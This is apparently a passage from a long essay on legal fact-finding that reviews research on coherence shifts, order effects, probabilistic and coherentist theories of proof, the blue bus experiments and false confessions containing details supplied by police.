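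*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) found the opposite, even though participants gave verdicts only at the end. In the larger of its two studies, 332 people decided whether a man had stolen money from his company's safe. Convictions were roughly 10 points lower when the incriminating evidence came first and the exculpating evidence last than when the two were mixed, and almost 15 points higher when the exculpating evidence came first. So waiting until the end to decide does not reliably protect a fact-finder from order effects. To guard against false convictions, Engel and colleagues recommend letting the defence speak last, as German law does. American federal rules, by contrast, let the prosecution reply to the defence's closing argument.

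This experiment comes closer to having a correct answer than the Johnson one. Engel and colleagues made the evidence so strong that a probability calculation put the chance of Hans's guilt above 99.9%. Participants who made no interim judgment gave far lower estimates, averaging about 54% when the exculpating evidence came last and 69% when it came first. If the calculation is right, putting the exculpating evidence last moved people further from the truth in this case. But the calculation depends on how one interprets facts such as an eyewitness's confidence, and witnesses who are 99% sure may be wrong much more than 1% of the time.

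Qiao and Lagnado used a different standard, based on each participant's own opinions. They asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not, and calculated the probability of guilt those answers implied. People's estimates generally matched the calculations when they judged the evidence piece by piece, but sometimes differed when they judged the second side's evidence as a whole. In the first study, for example, those who heard the defence last put the probability of guilt at 50%, while their answers implied 63%. They seem to have given the defence evidence more weight than they realised.

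However, agreement with jurors' own ratings of the evidence is a limited test of accuracy, because jurors who already favour one side may rate the evidence to suit it and then combine those ratings perfectly.

### How evidence and conclusions adjust to each other

Dan Simon and his colleagues have argued that this is roughly what people do. In their theory of coherence-based reasoning, the evidence influences the conclusion, and the emerging conclusion also changes how people see the evidence. Researchers describe this as a network of claims, such as "the eyewitness is right" or "the defendant is guilty". Each claim strengthens the claims it supports and weakens those it conflicts with, and the network keeps adjusting until the claims fit together as well as they can. This is called constraint satisfaction, because each claim limits how strongly a person can hold the others. According to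 Engel and colleagues, people are mostly unaware of this process and notice only the result, perhaps as a sense that one interpretation is simply right.

In an invented example of how a slight preference can grow, a juror rates the reliability of an eyewitness at 60 out of 100 and the defendant's alibi at 40, which gives guilt a lead of 20. At each step, the juror adds a quarter of the current lead to the witness's original rating and subtracts the same amount from the alibi's original rating.

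| Step | Eyewitness | Alibi | Lead for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 68.75 | 31.25 | 37.5 |

The ratings eventually settle at 70 and 30. The lead has doubled to 40, although the juror has learned nothing new. Another juror who started with the opposite ratings would finish at 30 and 70, so the two would disagree much more than they did at the start. If each step used half of the lead instead of a quarter, the ratings would keep moving until they reached the ends of the scale.

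Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable. Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, gives the example of a juror who hears incriminating fingerprint evidence and becomes more sceptical of an alibi. A juror following Bayes' theorem would do the same, because the fingerprints make it less likely that the defendant was elsewhere. But the juror would be wrong to then treat the weakened alibi as a further reason to believe in guilt, because that counts the fingerprints twice. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the fingerprints that alibi witnesses of this kind are generally unreliable.

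Carbone describes how Simon and colleagues measured such changes. Participants first read short, unrelated scenarios and rated the evidence in them, for example by judging how likely it was that an eyewitness had identified the right person. They then read about a trial with the same kinds of evidence and reasonable arguments on both sides. The experimenters asked them to imagine being a young judge and to wait for a senior judge's opinion before deciding. While they waited, they said which way they were leaning and rated the evidence again. The experimenters then told them that the senior judge would not give an opinion, and the participants gave a verdict, said how confident they were in it and rated the evidence a final time.

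At the start, people's ratings of different items of evidence were largely unrelated, so someone who trusted the eyewitness was not especially likely to trust the fingerprints. In less than an hour, the ratings came to agree with each other and with the verdict, a change called a coherence shift. People who went on to acquit, for example, gave more credit to evidence of innocence and less to evidence of guilt. About half of the participants convicted and half acquitted, yet nearly all chose the highest or second-highest level of confidence.

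That last result is the hardest to defend. A juror can rationally revise an opinion of an eyewitness after hearing the rest of the case, so a change in ratings does not by itself prove an error. But when a case divides people evenly, they have little reason to be nearly certain about either side.

The shifts can be fairly small for any single item. Engel and colleagues asked for ratings on an 11-point scale, first in everyday scenarios, such as a witness identifying someone who had brought flowers for a colleague, and then after the verdict on Hans. On average, ratings moved towards the verdict by 4% of the scale in one study and 5% in the other. The order of the evidence did not affect the size of the shift, so coherence shifts do not seem to explain why the last evidence had more influence. Small shifts can still add up if they go in the same direction. If a juror exaggerated twelve independent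 likelihood ratios by 10% each, always in favour of guilt, the final odds would be about three times too high.

People do something similar outside court. A chapter by Montgomery in Klein's collection describes house-hunters who came to see the advantages of a new home as more important and those of their old home as less important. But Montgomery's colleagues did not always find this tendency when people chose between options on a questionnaire and did not have to fill in missing information.

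These shifts matter to appeal courts, which may decide that a trial judge's mistake in admitting some evidence was harmless because the other evidence was enough to convict. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, point out that this reasoning can fail because the improper evidence may have changed how jurors saw the rest, and setting it aside afterwards does not undo that. For instance, a jury that heard about an inadmissible confession might have found a hesitant eyewitness more convincing because of it.

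### Standards of proof and stated probabilities

Glöckner and Engel also tested whether coherence shifts keep the standard of proof from affecting verdicts. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. If jurors can make the evidence seem stronger without noticing, they might respond to the stricter standard with a bigger shift and convict just as often.

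The American model instructions for the two standards changed conviction rates in the intended direction, and coherence shifts did not cancel the effect. However, participants gave inappropriate numerical estimates of the probability each standard required. The results are still better for the law than the theory might have suggested, because even people who change how they read the evidence as they decide can become more cautious when a judge asks them to.

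The results for the strength of the evidence were more worrying. Glöckner and Engel greatly changed the probabilities stated in the case while keeping the general facts the same, but neither the conviction rate nor the estimated probability of a conviction changed.

One possible reason is that people checked only coverage, as a juror might with Johnson's knife. Suppose a witness sees a car of the defendant's type near the scene of a theft. The story of the theft explains the sighting equally well whether one in ten local cars is of that type or one in a thousand, but the likelihood ratio could be 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

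This comes closer than the order experiments to showing that people can prefer a good story to the best-supported one. Verdicts here did not change with the strength of the evidence, whereas the order experiments showed only that rearranging the same evidence can change them. But the insensitivity may be specific to numbers. People often struggle to judge a figure with nothing to compare it to, and might respond properly to the difference between a common car and a very rare one if they saw both. Glöckner and Engel recommend making such information easier to evaluate.

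### Attempts to reduce coherence shifts

Carbone had 306 mock jurors rate the evidence at several points in a criminal case. He randomised the order of the evidence and which items favoured each side, so that the results did not depend on one particular arrangement, a possible weakness in earlier studies. The ratings became more consistent with each other and moved towards the jurors' early leanings. Those leanings also affected how jurors interpreted later ambiguous evidence. Their general attitudes to prosecution and defence before the trial predicted the direction and size of the shifts, and they did not realise how much their ratings had changed. Carbone also tried several ways of reducing the shifts.

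He asked some participants to justify their decisions and some to play devil's advocate as they considered each piece of evidence. Neither request reduced the shifts. This makes sense if people don't notice that their view of the evidence has changed. Someone who has come to distrust an alibi can give honest reasons, which will sound good because the rest of the evidence now seems to support them. A juror may also be able to argue the other side without believing it any more than before, although this should help more than justifying a decision, since it directs attention to what the favoured story leaves out.

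Carbone then had mock jurors read the defence case either immediately after the prosecution's case or after a delay, because a prompt reply might reach people before they had settled on the prosecution's story. Shifts were slightly smaller without the delay, but only among people who acquitted, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). It is also hard to interpret because the timing could have affected who acquitted. A prompt reply may be worth testing again, but this experiment gives little reason to change trial procedure.

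Asking people for an interim judgment did not reliably change their final verdicts in experiments by Engel and colleagues. This matters because some legal systems require a judge to assess the evidence before the trial begins, and an early opinion could stick. The experiments asked about half of the participants which way they were leaning after they had seen half of the evidence. In the larger study, 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilt, compared with 12% of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. By the end, those who saw the exculpating evidence first thought guilt more likely (64%) than those who saw the incriminating evidence first (53%). Engel and colleagues interpret this as people correcting for an unbalanced start. It may also be that the later evidence had more influence, in which case people overcame their first impression without recognising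 that it was one-sided.

Carbone found coherence shifts in every group he tested except practising public defenders, lawyers who represent people who cannot afford to pay. He gave them a case to study how shifts might affect plea bargaining. Public defenders regularly have to estimate how a case will look to others, such as prosecutors and jurors, and this habit may help them keep their view of each item separate from the side they favour. But failing to find a shift is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, and Carbone did not compare lawyers and jurors directly. Testing whether legal experience makes the difference would require an experiment in which both groups judge the same case.

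## When coherence is evidence of truth

Choosing the most coherent story would do little harm if coherent stories were usually true. How often they are true depends on where their coherence comes from. It may come from several people seeing the same event, or from one person tidying up an account.

### Added detail

A story with more details is never more probable than the same story with fewer, because each added detail could be wrong. Suppose Mara says that Owen was still angry that evening, that he drove home along the lane, and that his van hit the fence. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%, the same as for the three inferences about Johnson's knife. The claim that his van hit the fence must be at least that probable on its own, because it could be true even if Owen was calm. Yet the longer story is easier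 to believe, because anger gives him a reason to drive carelessly.

Legal scholars call a version of this the conjunction problem. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to prove several elements, such as carelessness, causation and damage, and each must be more likely true than not. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives the example of three elements that each have a probability of 0.6. If the elements are independent, the probability of the whole claim is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. A jury that checks the elements one at a time would find for the plaintiff even though the claim is probably false.

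Schwartz and Sober think this rarely matters in practice, because the elements of a real claim are seldom independent. For example, a careless driver is more likely than a careful one to have caused the crash. Suppose the first element has a probability of 0.6, the second has a probability of 0.9 if the first is true, and the third has a probability of 0.95 if both are true. The whole claim then has a probability of about 0.51, even if each element has a probability of only 0.6 on its own. They also argue that most American jury instructions require proof of every element but do not make that proof sufficient. A jury can therefore first decide whether the whole claim is probably true, then use the elements as a check.

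The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes another reply, from Edward Cheng, who would have the jury compare the plaintiff's claim with each alternative separately. If two independent elements each have a probability of 0.7, the chance that both are true is 0.49. There is a 0.21 chance that only the first is true, a 0.21 chance that only the second is true, and a 0.09 chance that neither is true. The plaintiff's claim is more than twice as likely as any one of these alternatives. But Rafal Urbaniak objected that the three alternatives add up to 0.51, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

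The same reasoning led the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield to argue in 1994 that coherence is not a guide to truth. People often make a set of claims more coherent by adding an explanation, which is itself another claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with three people talking about an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. His claim makes the set more coherent, but the three claims together cannot be more probable than the first two.

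Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 that this argument ignores the fact that Rick said it. Some invented figures show the difference his report makes. Suppose that of every 100 animals Tweety might be, one is a penguin, one is another flightless bird, 48 are birds that fly, and 50 are neither birds nor able to fly. Each person makes their report with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 14%. After Rick has spoken, the chance that all three are right is about 38%.

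A detail can therefore make the whole story more probable if it has its own witness, but not if someone adds it only to fill a gap, even though it may improve the story just as much. Griffin borrows Stephen King's term "musta-been" for an obvious answer that readers supply when a story leaves it out. The juror who decided that Johnson went back to the bar for revenge supplied something like this. The guess may have been right, but it was not a further reason to believe the rest of the story.

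### Agreement between independent sources

Suppose a witness has an 80% chance of reporting that Owen's van hit the fence if it did, and a 30% chance if it did not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. If a listener starts with a 50% belief that the van hit the fence, the report changes the odds from even to about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 73%. If a second witness of the same quality independently reports the same thing, multiplying the odds by the ratio again raises the probability to about 88%.

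But if the second witness only repeats the first, the listener should stay at 73%. The second report would have matched the first whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If there is an even chance that the second witness copied the first, the second ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.4, and the listener should reach about 79%.

"Independent" here means conditionally independent, meaning that once we take the truth of the matter as given, one witness's report makes no difference to the probability of the other's. Two good witnesses to the same event will still tend to agree, because the event affects what both of them say.

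The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between such witnesses can establish a story even when none of them is very reliable. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so several are very unlikely to invent the same one. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a burglary, and that each witness names the right person 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. One witness raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 10% to 30%. Two who agree raise it to about 62%, and three to about 86%.

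This depends on the witnesses' mistakes being independent. If they all saw the same photograph of a suspect in a newspaper, their mistakes would tend to agree too. Investigators can also destroy the independence of a confession by revealing details of the crime to the suspect, who then repeats them.

Lewis thought that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, a later defender of coherence, argued that enough agreement between independent witnesses would be convincing even if no report was worth anything alone. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved that Lewis was right if "independent" means conditionally independent. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of 1s gives 1. Three witnesses who named suspects at random would leave the probability at 10%, even if they all named the same suspect.

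Huemer has since avoided the proof's conclusion by dropping conditional independence. Suppose two witnesses each say "yes" half the time, whatever the truth, but always give the same answer when "yes" is correct and agree only half the time when it isn't. One witness's answer alone is no evidence either way, but two answers of "yes" are twice as likely when "yes" is correct as when it isn't. Witnesses could behave like this, but we would need a reason to think they do. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence*, admits that it is no clearer how a defender of coherence could justify this assumption than the original ones.

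Fact-finders can easily overcount independent sources. Julie Jensen left a letter with her neighbour, and Griffin reports that in her last weeks she also made similar remarks to a police officer, a teacher of one of her sons, and her sister-in-law. Together, their accounts are strong evidence that she said she was afraid. But they all heard it from her, so they count as one source on what her husband was planning. The remarks are also roughly what one would expect if, as the defence argued, she wanted to frame him, although a longer deception may be less likely than a single deceptive letter.

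*Legal Probabilism* gives the example of Janet and Malcolm Collins, whom Los Angeles police arrested for a robbery in 1964 because they matched a description of the robbers. The prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume probabilities for six features, including a man with a beard (1 in 10), a man with a moustache (1 in 4) and an interracial couple in a car (1 in 1,000). Multiplying all six gave a probability of 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because the features were not independent. Men with beards, for example, often have moustaches. The individual probabilities had no reliable source either.

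Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million were accurate, it would be the probability that an innocent couple matched, which is different from the probability that a matching couple was innocent. If the probability that the Collinses were guilty was 1 in 6 million before considering the match, the match would raise it to only about 67%.

### The impossibility results

Lewis's argument might suggest that fact-finders could score how well a set of reports fits together and treat a higher score as a sign of truth. Philosophers have proposed many such scores. One, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that two claims are both true by what it would be if they were unrelated:

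coherence of A and B = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

If two witnesses make exactly the same claim, and its prior probability is h, the score is 1 ÷ h. Agreement on a claim with a prior probability of 10% scores 10, and agreement on one with a prior probability of 40% scores 2.5. This fits the intuition that agreement is more striking when the claim is specific and unlikely.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved that no score of this kind can be a general guide to truth, even in a simple case with two witnesses who agree. In his model, each witness has a probability r of being completely reliable. Otherwise the witness is useless and makes the claim with probability h, whether or not it is true. After both witnesses make the claim, its probability is

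(h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

The table applies this formula to the two cases above.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Agreed claim had a prior of 10% (score 10) | Agreed claim had a prior of 40% (score 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 64% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The agreement with the higher score is more likely to be true if the witnesses are probably reliable, but less likely if they are probably unreliable. An improbable claim is less likely to be true to begin with, but agreement on it is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Which effect is greater depends on r, and the score contains no information about r. Olsson's proof covers every score that depends only on the probabilities of the claims themselves, except those that give every case of full agreement the same value and so can't tell these cases apart.

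Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had published a similar result in 2003. They compared two sets of three claims, with the same prior probability that all three were true. One set was more likely than the other to be true when the sources had low reliability, but less likely when they had high reliability. Their main proof treats reliability as fixed, whereas in Olsson's model a listener can become more confident in witnesses who agree. Olsson points out that their example does not rule out a coherence score that gives those two sets the same value.

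Both results assume that each source has some credibility and that the sources are conditionally independent, which ought to favour coherence. Their assumption that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims' contents is more debatable, as is their choice of what to hold constant when comparing cases. Huemer objects to the assumption with the example of one witness who repeats an unlikely story several times. The contents are the same as if several witnesses had each told it once, but only the several witnesses seem impressively coherent. Olsson lets the prior probability of the claims vary between the cases he compares. Huemer notes that if each claim's prior probability stays the same, a higher Shogenji score does mean that the claims are more likely to be true together.

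The results therefore still allow a looser connection between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent of two sets of statements was usually also the more probable, for almost all of the established coherence scores. A juror could reasonably treat coherence as a hint. But Hastie and Pennington thought that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources. The table shows why that would be a serious mistake, because a juror who has no idea how reliable the witnesses are cannot tell how strong their agreement is as evidence.

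Paul Thagard's theory of coherence depends on explanation instead of probability. It gives observations some credibility of their own and treats a story as less coherent if it needs more hypotheses to explain the same thing. Olsson doubts that this would avoid the problem, because the content of a set of claims would still not determine how likely they are to be true. Ted Poston disagrees, at least about the earlier argument against BonJour, which he thinks depends on using probability.

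### Stories as networks of probabilities

In *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*, Vlek, Prakken and colleagues try to keep what is useful about stories while using Bayesian networks to calculate how probable the stories are. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a claim and arrows connect claims that affect each other's probability. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its claim for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. When someone enters a piece of evidence, a computer works out how the other probabilities change.

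Vlek and colleagues represent each story with a scenario node that points to all of the story's parts. If the scenario is true, every part must be true, but some parts may still be true if the scenario is false. This lets evidence for one part support the others, an effect they call transfer of evidential support. In their example, someone comes home to a broken window, immediately thinks of a burglary and expects to find things missing.

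Suppose, with invented figures, that the burglary scenario has a prior probability of 10%. If it is false, there is a 10% chance of a broken window and, independently, a 5% chance that something is missing. Before seeing the window, the homeowner should put the chance that something is missing at 14.5%. The broken window raises the probability of the burglary scenario to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. The chance that something is missing therefore rises to about 55%, before the homeowner has checked.

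Jurors can legitimately reason from a coherent story in this way without changing their view of the window to suit the burglary, as they would in a coherence shift. But this works only because burglaries tend to involve both broken windows and missing property. Proof that Mara and Owen quarrelled supports her claim about the van much less, because quarrels about parking and collisions with fences do not usually go together.

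To compare stories, Vlek and colleagues put them into one network and add a constraint that exactly one is true. They expand a part of a story into smaller events only if evidence bears on those events or might be found for them. For instance, a break-in needs more detail if the police have a broken window to explain, but a long account of the burglar's reasons may be unnecessary. This helps keep out details that improve the story but cannot be tested.

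Vlek and colleagues tried the method on a real Dutch case, in which a court convicted the owner of a boarding house in Anjum of murdering Leo de Jager. Legal scholars later reinvestigated the case as part of a project on possible wrongful convictions. The exercise showed that the method could represent a complicated case, but not that it gives the right answer. Many of the probabilities are the user's own estimates, and Vlek and colleagues describe the network as a tool for organising a judge's or juror's thoughts.

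They hope it will stop a good story from pushing out a true one. It could do this by separating a story's plausibility before the evidence, which becomes the prior probability of the scenario node, from the support the evidence gives it. But a user who finds a story compelling might give it a high prior. The constraint is also a risk if the true story is missing. A network containing only a collision with Owen's van and a collision with somebody else's would divide all the probability between them, even though neither happened. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks in Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Settings* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of modelling scenarios when the list is complete and when it is not.

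### How editing weakens the signal

Fact-finders at a trial mostly hear accounts that advocates have prepared. An advocate can remove contradictions, put events in a clear order and suggest reasons for what people did. This changes how much a listener can learn from an account's coherence.

Suppose 60% of true accounts and 30% of false ones are smooth, meaning consistent and complete, before anyone edits them. Smoothness then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a listener who gives an account a 50% chance of being true should raise that to about 67% if it is smooth. Now suppose advocates edit all the accounts, so that 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones are smooth. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90), and the same listener should move only to about 51%.

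More generally, let e be the fraction of rough accounts that an advocate manages to make smooth, and suppose it is the same for true and false accounts. The likelihood ratio of smoothness is

(0.6 + 0.4e) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7e)

This is 2 when e is 0, about 1.2 when e is 0.5, and 1 when e is 1. False accounts gain more from editing because more of them were rough to begin with. The advocates in the example smooth a little over 85% of rough accounts, whether true or false.

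A listener who does not allow for the editing will be too confident, and the error grows as accounts accumulate. Suppose five otherwise independent witnesses each give a smooth account after this kind of preparation. A listener who still gives each account a ratio of 2 would go from 50% to 97%, when the correct ratio should take them only to about 57%. These figures concern only the smoothness of the accounts, and what the witnesses say may be good evidence for other reasons.

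If an account is still rough after editing, that is some evidence that it is false. In the example, 5% of true accounts and 10% of false ones stay rough, so a false account is twice as likely to stay rough as a true one. However, the listener may seldom be able to use this clue, because so few accounts of either kind stay rough.

Editing might help false accounts less than this. If advocates could make 95% of true accounts smooth but only 40% of false ones, the ratio would be about 2.4, which is better than with no editing. This could happen if false accounts contained contradictions that an opponent would expose no matter how carefully the advocate prepared the account.

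### Comparing explanations

The arguments so far use probability as the standard for judging a story. *Clarifying relative plausibility* defends a rival account of legal proof, which Allen and Pardo have developed over about three decades. On their theory, a fact-finder in a civil case should compare the plaintiff's whole explanation of the evidence with the defendant's, and find for the side whose explanation is more plausible. Coherence, consistency and how well an explanation draws different facts together all contribute to its plausibility. Allen and Pardo offer the theory mainly as the best account of how trials work. But if it also describes a good way to decide facts, jurors who choose the better story may be reasoning well.

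The theory suits jurors, who rarely have any basis for an exact probability but can often say which of two accounts explains the evidence better. Allen and Pardo also claim that judging each explanation as a whole avoids the conjunction problem.

In *What is Relative Plausibility?*, Schwartz and Sober reply that the theory is too vague to assess and could mean three different things. On one reading, it uses ordinary probability but rejects the requirement that a claim be more than 50% likely. Allen and Pardo seem to have this reading in mind when they discuss a case where the plaintiff's account has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has a probability of 0.2. They think the plaintiff should win because the plaintiff's account is twice as likely to be true.

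The remaining 0.4 is a problem because it belongs to possibilities that neither side has presented. If the defendant would not be liable under any of them, a verdict for the plaintiff has a 60% chance of being wrong. If the defendant would be liable under at least a quarter of that remaining probability, the verdict is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The jury cannot tell which is the case just by comparing the two stories. Similarly, Mara's story might be more plausible than any single alternative Owen could think of, but less likely than all the other ways a fence can fall down combined.

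Schwartz and Sober doubt that jurors consciously leave so much room for unknown possibilities. Jurors may assume that one of the two sides is right, or fill the gaps with speculation, as the story model suggests. Either way, the probabilities of the accounts they consider would add up to 1. They would then consider the more plausible account more than 50% likely, so the theory would give the same verdict as the usual standard.

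The theory might instead mean only that jurors consider the probability of a whole claim without working out a number for every part. Few people who favour probabilistic accounts of proof would object to that. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and probability in juridical proof*, points out that jurors can also apply a probabilistic rule to whole stories, either by comparing them or by using a fixed threshold. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds the theory an attractive description of fact-finding and sees no conflict with Bayesian methods.

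Finally, plausibility might not follow the rules of probability at all. Schwartz and Sober then ask whether "X and Y" can be more plausible than X alone. If it can, a fact-finder could prefer a longer story to a shorter one that must be at least as likely to be true. If it cannot, it is unclear how the theory avoids the conjunction problem. Allen and Pardo reply that numbers assigned to disputed events are not meaningful without further support. Schwartz and Sober compare such numbers to the volume setting on a television, where 60 is louder than 20 even if the scale is arbitrary.

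Research on jurors does not settle the dispute. People who tell themselves a story may still be judging how probable it is, so the story model fits either theory. Hastie (2019), in *The case for relative plausibility theory*, considers relative plausibility the most valid of the competing descriptions of jurors, though a sketchy one. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, also tends to agree with Allen and Pardo's conclusion but criticises them for offering no data or testable hypotheses, a gap he thinks the story model cannot fill. He warns that judging evidence as a whole can distort it and make people overconfident, as in coherence shifts.

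*Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) offers a natural compromise by recommending that fact-finders use only those qualities of an explanation that make it more likely to be true. Coverage of independently gathered evidence would often count. Smoothness would count in an account that a witness gives unprompted, but hardly at all in one edited as heavily as in the earlier example.

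### The blue bus experiments

Experiments published by the psychologist Gary Wells in 1992 suggest that verdicts depend on more than how probable people think a claim is. Participants read about a woman who saw a bus hit and kill her dog but could not tell which company's bus it was. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on the road and the Gray Bus Company ran the other 20%. Another group heard from an attendant whose records placed a blue bus on the road at the right time, and from a second witness who said such records were wrong 20% of the time.

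Both groups in Wells's experiment put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at 80% on average, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second. Participants in Glöckner and Engel's experiment had failed to adjust their estimates when the stated probabilities changed, whereas Wells's participants understood the probability and still reached different verdicts.

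Wells then tried to make the two kinds of evidence more alike. In one version, an official testified that tyre tracks at the scene matched 80% of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20% of its rival's. In another, the official used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time and said he believed a particular blue bus had hit the dog. People again gave a probability of about 80% in both, but they tended to find the company liable only in the second. Wells suggested that people want evidence whose correctness depends on what happened. If a grey bus hit the dog, the official's belief is wrong, but the traffic figures are still right.

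Keith Niedermeier, Norbert Kerr and Lawrence Messé proposed in 1999 that people instead ask how easily they can imagine the other company's bus hitting the dog. In one version, the official admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a grey bus. Participants who found this easier to picture were less likely to hold the Blue Bus Company liable, even though they gave the same probability as others. This fits the story model's idea of uniqueness, because a clear rival story seems to reduce support for a verdict without lowering the stated probability.

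Fairness may matter as well. In later experiments by Hal Arkes and colleagues, people who thought it unfair to blame the company without proof of its direct involvement were much more likely to find in its favour. *Legal Probabilism* also describes a concern about incentives. A company that had to pay because of its share of the traffic would pay whether or not its drivers were careful. Some scholars give the traffic figures a likelihood ratio of 1, because a plaintiff could present the same figures whatever the company had done, but Christian Dahlman argues that, on plausible assumptions, the ratio for such statistics is well above 1.

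These may be good reasons for a legal system to reject bare statistics, but rejecting them makes verdicts less accurate. If a blue bus is responsible in 80% of such accidents, a fact-finder who always blamed the Blue Bus Company would be right 80% of the time. People who found the company liable in 8.2% of cases, with no way to tell which cases those should be, would be right about 25% of the time. If they found it liable in 67.1% of cases, they would be right about 60% of the time.

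## False stories that persuade at trial

In the blue bus experiments, people refused to act on a claim they thought was probably true. Fact-finders can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false claim because it comes with a convincing story. Trials seldom reveal such mistakes, but researchers can study stories they asked people to invent and confessions that DNA tests later disproved.

### True and invented stories

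The political scientists Lance Bennett and Martha Feldman reported an early test in their book *Reconstructing Reality in the Courtroom* (1981). Students told stories, some true and some invented, and other students guessed which were true. The listeners did no better than chance. They tended to believe a story if they could easily see how its people, actions, motives and setting fitted together, and to doubt it if some of those connections were missing or ambiguous.

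In this experiment, unlike those on the order of evidence, each story was known to be true or false. If well-connected stories had been true more often, listeners who relied on the connections should have beaten chance. They didn't, which suggests that the invented stories held together about as well as the true ones.

These listeners had only the story to go on, whereas jurors also hear other witnesses, cross-examination and physical evidence. In a passage that Griffin quotes, Bennett and Feldman doubt that people will often believe a story with no evidence behind it, but expect people to reject some well-documented accounts because they are poorly structured. Owen, for example, might lose even with a photograph of the fallen fence if nobody explained what it meant. Griffin also cites Simon, who thinks true evidence is more likely than false evidence to make a good story. Both views could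 be right, since it is easier to keep an invented anecdote coherent than a false account that has to fit phone records and other people's testimony.

### Consistency as a sign of honesty

Liars often don't change their stories, though many people expect them to and cross-examiners look for contradictions. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall suggested that this is because liars prepare a version and try to repeat it, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, forgetting some details and recalling new ones. In *The Inconsistent Suspect* (2014), Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag reviewed experiments that compared truthful and lying suspects. Liars were often as consistent as truth-tellers from one interview to the next, and pairs of liars often matched each other at least as well as honest pairs did.

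Contradictions between a suspect's account and the evidence were more useful, especially if the interviewer held the evidence back until the suspect had given an account. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one suspect about a staged theft. Trainees taught to hold back the evidence correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in about 85% of cases, compared with 56% for the others. Guilty suspects who did not know what the police had found tended to deny things the evidence showed. Checking an account against outside facts can therefore help separate truth from lies, but only while the suspect does not know those facts.

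### Confessions with details from the police

Police rely on the same principle when a suspect confesses. They keep some details of a crime secret, so that a suspect who volunteers them appears to have been there. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), Garrett studied 40 people in the United States who had confessed to rape or murder and were later cleared by DNA tests. In 36 of the 38 cases for which he obtained court records, police reported that the suspect had described specific details of the crime. In 27, detectives stressed that the details were not public or that other evidence confirmed them. Yet none of these people had been at the scene. Garrett concludes that in many of the cases the police probably revealed the details during questioning, perhaps without realising it.

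One of the 40 was Jeffrey Deskovic, who was 17 when a New York jury convicted him of raping and murdering a 15-year-old classmate. He had wanted to help solve the crime, and police questioned him for hours over several sessions. According to the police, he drew an accurate diagram that included details they had never made public. He also said he had hit the girl with a Gatorade bottle lying on the path. Officers testified that they searched the scene the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. The prosecutor told jurors that the detectives had disclosed none of their evidence to Deskovic or anyone else they interviewed. Deskovic served more than 15 years before new DNA tests matched another man, who confessed and pleaded guilty.

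The statement and the bottle cap appeared to confirm each other, but if the police had mentioned the bottle to Deskovic, the match added no more than a second witness who copies the first. Extra details make the confession more impressive without solving this problem. A juror may rightly think that nobody could guess ten details correctly, but a detective could supply all ten in one long conversation.

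The jury therefore had to decide whether the detectives had revealed anything, with little evidence except their word. Police had a tape recorder at one session but turned it on and off, and recorded only 35 minutes. Officers recorded 22 of the interrogations Garrett studied, none completely. A partial recording can mislead jurors, because they may hear a suspect tell a fluent story without hearing how he learned it.

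The 36 cases out of 38 are a share of false confessions, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of detailed confessions are false. These confessions had also held up at trial or led to a guilty plea, and then held up on later review, so unconvincing ones had mostly dropped out before Garrett could count them. Of the 40 people, 26 were under 18, mentally ill or intellectually disabled. Garrett could not usefully compare their confessions with true ones, because a guilty suspect knows the details anyway. The cases do establish that a confession can contain accurate inside details even when the person confessing had no inside knowledge.

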